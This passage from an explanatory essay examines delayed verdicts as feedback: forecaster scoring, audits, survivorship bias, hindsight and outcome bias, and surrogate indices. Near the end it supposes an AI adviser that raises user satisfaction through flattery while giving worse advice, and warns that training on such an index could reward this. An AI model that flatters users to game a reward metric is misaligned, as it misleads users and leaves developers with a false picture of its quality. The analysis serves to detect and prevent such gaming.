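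Another approach is to score forecasters against one another. If nine people give a plan about a 0.7 chance of approval and a tenth says 0.1 without giving a reason, she may have misread the question, or she may have found a flaw the others missed. If she is penalized by the squared distance from the others' average, her penalty for an honest 0.1 is about 0.36, and she can avoid it by reporting their average instead. *Deep Funding* notes the same difficulty with judging jurors by how close they come to the final score, which "biases towards averages".

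If all ten forecasters overlook the cracks, they will agree with one another and score well, even under the surrogate scoring that Replication Markets used.

Random audits can show how much to trust the consistency and peer scores. The government could calculate both scores for all 1,000 forecasts, then see how well each predicts the real penalties on the 50 audited plans. Fifty audits give only a rough answer. If a score's correlation with the penalties is 0.3 in the sample, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.02 to 0.53, so the score might be quite informative about the other 950 forecasts or almost useless.

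## Where delayed verdicts fail as feedback

A random audit measures how well forecasters predict verdicts, but not whether those verdicts help the people who make the next decision. A verdict can come too late to matter, and honest judges can get it wrong even when nobody tries to influence them.

### Verdicts that arrive after the decision has been replaced

Online platforms face this problem constantly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Each large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, in which randomly chosen users get a changed version of the product. An experiment typically lasts three days to three months, but the companies care about results over a quarter or a year.

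If a company waits for users' later verdicts, they might concern a product that no longer exists. Suppose it replaces its chatbot every four months and asks users after a year whether the chatbot helped them. The verdict on version 1 arrives as version 4 comes out. If each replacement keeps 80 per cent of the behaviour users judged, only about half of it (0.8³ = 0.51) remains to be improved. Developers who trained on these verdicts would also be correcting answers that the current version might never write.

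Long experiments have a related weakness, because companies often keep improving the product during the test. After t months, a user's outcome is Y(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ), where Zᵢ is the version she had in month i. The experiment therefore evaluates the whole sequence of versions, but the company wants to evaluate the last one, which it intends to keep.

The best remedy is to keep a small random group on one version until the verdict arrives, although that group misses later improvements. It also helps to ask about choices that outlast any one version. A verdict in 2031 can show that a city's engineers tend to underestimate maintenance costs, even though it comes too late to change which flood plan the city adopted in 2026.

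### Verdicts from the people who stayed

Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments contain too many very active users and may miss people who didn't visit during the test. A survey after a year has a similar bias because it reaches only the people who are still there. In the table's invented example, a company changes its adviser and 1,000 customers use each version.

| | Old adviser | New adviser |
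|---|---|---|
| Customers who stay for a year | 900 | 700 |
| Approval among those who stay | 75% | 80% |
| Approval among those who leave | 20% | 20% |
| Approval among all 1,000 | 69.5% | 62% |

The company's survey shows approval rising from 75 to 80 per cent, but approval actually fell by 7.5 points. The new adviser drove away some of the customers it served badly, so the survey missed their complaints. The same could happen with a flood plan if the residents who lost most from it have moved out of the city.

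To avoid this, the company should draw its panel before anyone has left and put its effort into reaching those who leave. Interviewing even 50 of the 300 would show that their opinion is very different. For people who have died or can't be found, the company has to rely on records of what happened to them.

Companies also learn less about their worst ideas, because they stop experiments that are going badly. Sigerson and colleagues point out that long experiments therefore contain more evidence about good changes than about bad ones. Anyone who uses them to predict the effect of a harmful change has to assume that harm develops the same way benefit does.

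### Harm that no verdict can undo

Late feedback works best when people can repeat a decision and do better next time. If the first mistake destroys something irreplaceable, even an accurate verdict comes too late to prevent the loss.

A hypothetical new type of river wall would protect 100 estuaries better than their existing walls, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the design slowly destroys the marsh behind every wall. Any damage would become clear after ten years. Building all 100 walls at once means an expected loss of 20 marshes, while building five and waiting ten years reduces the expected loss to one.

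Waiting for the trial delays the extra protection at the other 95 sites. Let b be the value of a year's extra protection at one site, and M the net loss at a site if the marsh dies. Waiting avoids an expected loss of 0.2 × 95 × M = 19M, but forgoes an expected benefit of 0.8 × 95 × 10b = 760b, because the delay matters only if the design is safe. The trial is therefore worthwhile if M is more than 40b, which means that losing a marsh is worse than going without the extra protection for 40 years.

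A trial helps only if the harm appears in time and stays at the trial sites. It would help little if an invasive plant spread from the first wall to every other estuary. In such cases people have to act on forecasts, and they may do better to choose a plan that keeps other plans possible, even if its forecast verdict is slightly worse. The Thames review, for example, kept all the options for the end of the century open.

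### How knowing the outcome changes people's estimates

Even a timely verdict from the right people depends on how well they judge once they know what happened. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) reports three experiments on this with students in Israel.

In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group received only the passage. Each of the four other groups also read a final sentence that presented a different outcome as true, so three of the four received false information.

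In an experiment by Fischhoff, students who were not told who had won gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while students who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, the average estimate for an outcome was higher among students told it had happened, and the average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

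That increase isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone could learn about mountain warfare from news of a Gurkha victory. So in the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, students guessed the answers of other students who didn't know the outcome, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Knowing the outcome therefore made it harder for people to judge how likely it would have seemed, to themselves or to others, without that knowledge.

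Hindsight bias makes a panel reviewing a flood plan see a surprising flood as one the planners should have expected. The panel may also learn too little from the flood. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at his paper on the bias, warns that the extreme case is a "seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

Attempts to repeat the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference in their main tests, and an effect of only 0.12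 when they pooled all the comparisons. It is therefore hard to predict from these studies how large the bias would be in a real panel.

How much hindsight bias researchers find also depends on what they measure. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as 7.2 points closer to the outcome than they had been. But they also rated the outcome as 12.6 points less foreseeable and 8.5 points less inevitable than they had before it happened. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* treats the memory error partly as a side effect of learning, because it occurred alongside better estimates for new objects.

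A simple precaution is to ask judges for both a hindsight and a foresight estimate. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome with hindsight gave it an average probability of 58.85 per cent. When the researchers then asked for a foresight judgment, the same people lowered it to 49.22 per cent, close to the average for foresight judgments in the whole experiment. This is more encouraging than Fischhoff's second experiment, perhaps because making both judgments showed people how the two tasks differ. A panel could also read the forecasts the planners wrote at the time, which would be a better guide than memory.

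### Blaming the decision for bad luck

People can judge a decision unfairly even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* by telling participants the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate.

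Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician's decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across the seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still rated the successes higher.

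In medical cases, people may suspect that the physician knew something more, so another experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected the ratings even if he took the $200. Students rated that decision at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won.

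The replication evidence is stronger here than for Fischhoff's experiments. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online and showed each person only one outcome. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 or 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the patient or the physician had made the decision. The difference was 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not count. The students in the original study had seen both outcomes, and many repeated earlier answers they remembered, which probably reduced the effect in that study.

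An outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when judges don't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of all planners are careful and fail 10 per cent of the time, and the other half are careless and fail 40 per cent of the time. After a failure, the chance that the planner was careless rises from 0.5 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. But if the panel knows from the planner's calculations how careful she was, the failure adds no evidence about her care. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments knew what the decision-makers knew, and they still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly.

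Outcome bias therefore does the most damage when judges are asked whether a choice was wise. Judges should consider the outcome if the question is whether the choice turned out well. Organisers who want feedback on outcomes should ask that second question, and leave the quality of the decision to judges who see only what the planners knew.

### Averaging over many simulated outcomes

A verdict on one outcome is a poor guide to the next choice because the outcome depends so much on luck. Suppose plan A turns out well with probability 0.8 and plan B with probability 0.7. If judges see one outcome of each, A looks better with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, B looks better with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and otherwise they look equal. If judges rate 100 independent simulated outcomes of each plan, B looks better only about 5 per cent of the time.

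Averaging also makes outcome bias much less harmful. Each rating still depends on how its simulated future turned out, but good and bad futures count in proportion to their probability, much as a careful decision-maker would weigh them beforehand. A physician who operates on the man with the heart condition would get 92 per cent of her ratings from successes and 8 per cent from deaths, whether or not this patient actually survives.

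Like the overseer's ratings of the two river walls, these ratings must reflect how much is at stake. The simulations, like an audit, may also miss rare disasters, and averaging won't correct errors in the simulation itself.

### Judges who have got used to the result

People often react less strongly to a change as they get used to it. Sigerson and colleagues give an example from Pinterest, where badges, the small markers that draw people back to an app, increased daily users by 7 per cent at first but only 2.5 per cent later. Workshop participants agreed that such novelty effects are common, but not on how often these effects should change a decision.

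If people's ratings of their lives fade as they get used to a change, a late verdict can miss most of a plan's benefit or harm. Suppose residents of a town with a new riverside path rate their lives 2 points higher than residents of a similar town without one, and the gap shrinks by 30 per cent each year as they get used to the path. After ten years the gap is 2 × 0.7¹⁰ = 0.06 points, which is too small for most surveys to detect. A panel would conclude that the path made no difference, although people still walk on it every day.

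Whether the panel is wrong depends on what the city wants to know. If it wants to know how content residents are in 2036, their answers may be accurate. But those answers leave out how content they were in earlier years. Yearly ratings, added together, would show a gain of about 6.5 points over the decade. The residents' answers also leave out benefits that people no longer notice, such as a safe route to school. The city should therefore combine regular ratings with records of accidents, journeys and the like, which don't change as people get used to the benefits. People who have lived in both towns could also help, since they can compare them.

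### Judges whom the plan has changed

A plan can also change what its judges care about without anyone intending to win them over. Suppose half of a city's residents value quiet and half value driving. 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second would approve of a new motorway, or 50 per cent overall. After it opens, a third of the residents who value quiet move away, and people who value driving replace them. Approval rises to (1/3) × 20 + (2/3) × 80 = 60 per cent, even though nobody has changed their mind.

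In this case the city can correct the verdict by following the original residents wherever they go. Correcting it is harder when the residents themselves change. Someone who spends twenty years in a city built around cars may come to enjoy driving, but she might have come to love quiet streets if the city had chosen a park. Each plan could then win approval from the people whose tastes it shaped, so a forecast of approval wouldn't help the city choose between them.

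Christiano and colleagues' remedy is to ask people from one future to judge another. This would expose the problem but wouldn't settle whose values should count. Hanson's historians would raise the same difficulty, because they would apply the values of their own time. The city could at least make one forecast of traffic, noise and house prices and another of how much people will approve of them. Voters today could then apply their own values to the first forecast, and discuss any large predicted change in values before the city builds anything.

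### Predicting the late verdict from early signs

The usual way to avoid a long wait is to measure something now that predicts the verdict. Medical researchers may measure tumour size, for example, because survival takes years to observe. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several such early measures, called surrogates, into one prediction.

Their method uses two sets of data. An experiment records who received a treatment and what the early signs were, but not the final outcome. An older data set records the early signs and the final outcome, but not the treatment. From the older data, researchers estimate the surrogate index

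μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average final outcome Y for people with early signs s and background characteristics x. They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If treatment was random, its predicted long-term effect is the average index of the people who received it minus the average index of those who did not.

Suppose we want to predict how smaller classes affect high school graduation, and an experiment finds that they raise maths scores by 2 points and reading scores by 3. In the older data, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 1 percentage point higher. The predicted effect on the graduation rate is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

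The experiment has to compare similar people, and the link between early signs and outcomes has to be the same in both data sets. The key assumption, called surrogacy, is that once we know someone's early signs and background, knowing whether she received the treatment doesn't help us predict her final outcome. Smaller classes would violate it if they also gave children social skills that help them graduate but don't appear in test scores. We can't detect such a violation from the two data sets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

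Surrogacy can fail even if the treatment works entirely through the early signs. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a hidden cause of both the early signs and the outcome can bias the index. For example, people with a lot of free time may click more this week and also remain customers next year. A change that makes busy people click more won't give them free time, so the index will exaggerate the change's long-term effect. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method intended to account for hidden causes.

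The method can work very well. Athey and colleagues tested it on a California job training programme with nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and tried to estimate them using data from three others. An index based on the first six quarters gave estimates close to the real long-term effects. For employment rates, it also reduced the standard error by 35 per cent, because it leaves out much of the luck that affects people's later careers.

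They could check the index because the nine years had already passed. They recommend building a "library" of indices that have matched real outcomes in several studies, for researchers to use on similar programmes later. The library would help less with a new kind of programme, which may work differently.

### When satisfaction rises and approval falls

Suppose a company knows from past users that 70 per cent of those satisfied with its AI adviser at the end of a conversation approved of the advice a year later, compared with 40 per cent of the others. At present half of its users are satisfied, so later approval is 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 40 = 55 per cent. A new version raises satisfaction to 60 per cent. The surrogate index predicts that approval will rise to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58 per cent.

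The prediction is right only if satisfaction means the same thing as before. The table compares it with two other possibilities.

| | Satisfied users | Later approval among satisfied users | Later approval among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| New version, as the index predicts | 60% | 70% | 58% |
| Newly satisfied users got no better advice | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| The new version flatters users and advises them worse | 60% | 50% | 46% |

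In the third row, the extra 10 per cent of users enjoy the conversation more but approve at the old rate of 40 per cent. Satisfied users as a group then approve at (50 × 70 + 10 × 40)/60 = 65 per cent, and total approval doesn't change. If their rate is below 65 per cent, the new version is worse than the old one. In the last row, flattery has replaced some of the good advice. The company expects a gain of 3 points and gets a loss of 9, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

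No number of satisfaction ratings would reveal this, because the ratings are accurate. The company needs some late verdicts on the new version. About 70 from randomly chosen users would make the gap between 58 and 46 per cent twice its standard error. To tell 58 from 55 per cent, the company would need about 1,100.

### What platforms have learned from long experiments

The experts at the workshop thought such reversals were rare. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments in which the results after two weeks and after two months led to the same decision 95 per cent of the time. The best early sign was often the outcome itself, measured over a shorter period. But two months is early compared with a ten-year verdict, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on longer periods is scarce.

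The known reversals tend to involve changes in quality, which makes them relevant to the flattering adviser. Facebook removed some quality rules, including those against clickbait, from its ranking system for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, and viewing time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. Either company would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the first few weeks of results.

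An index can also stop working when people begin to act on it. Suppose users who return after seven days are usually still active after sixty, and a team starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. More people would return on the seventh day because of the notification, not because they found the service useful, so their return would no longer predict activity at sixty days. The workshop participants generally thought an index was reliable only for the kind of change it came from.

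The researchers preferred to learn indices from past experiments rather than from ordinary user data, since random assignment removes many hidden causes. That requires at least as many long experiments as there are early signs in the index, and few platforms have enough. Chance can also mislead the researchers. If one group happens to have more enthusiastic users, its early and late figures will both be high, so the two will seem related even if the tested change did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users in half at random, then taking the early figures from one half and the late figures from the other.

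Companies have also used predicted long-term outcomes to choose how to treat each customer, which is closer to training. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to decide which customers to target. After the first month, the index's estimate of the treatment's effect was indistinguishable from the one based on actual 18-month revenue. A targeting rule that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing practice. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the rule based on the index gave similar results to one based on the actual long-term outcome, but there was too little data to rule out important differences.

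By 2026 Meta was building a model from past experiments to predict the long-term effects of new ones. Sigerson and colleagues discuss such predictions as a way to evaluate changes, not as a training reward. They suggest a similar problem may arise when a company adjusts a chatbot's language model or standing instructions, but their evidence comes mainly from services such as social media, search and streaming.

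Using an index as the reward for an AI assistant would optimize the index much harder than a few launch decisions do, and training might well raise satisfaction through flattery. The developers would need to keep collecting late verdicts from a random group of users and re-estimate the index whenever the assistant's behaviour changed, because the old data came from people who had never talked to the new assistant.
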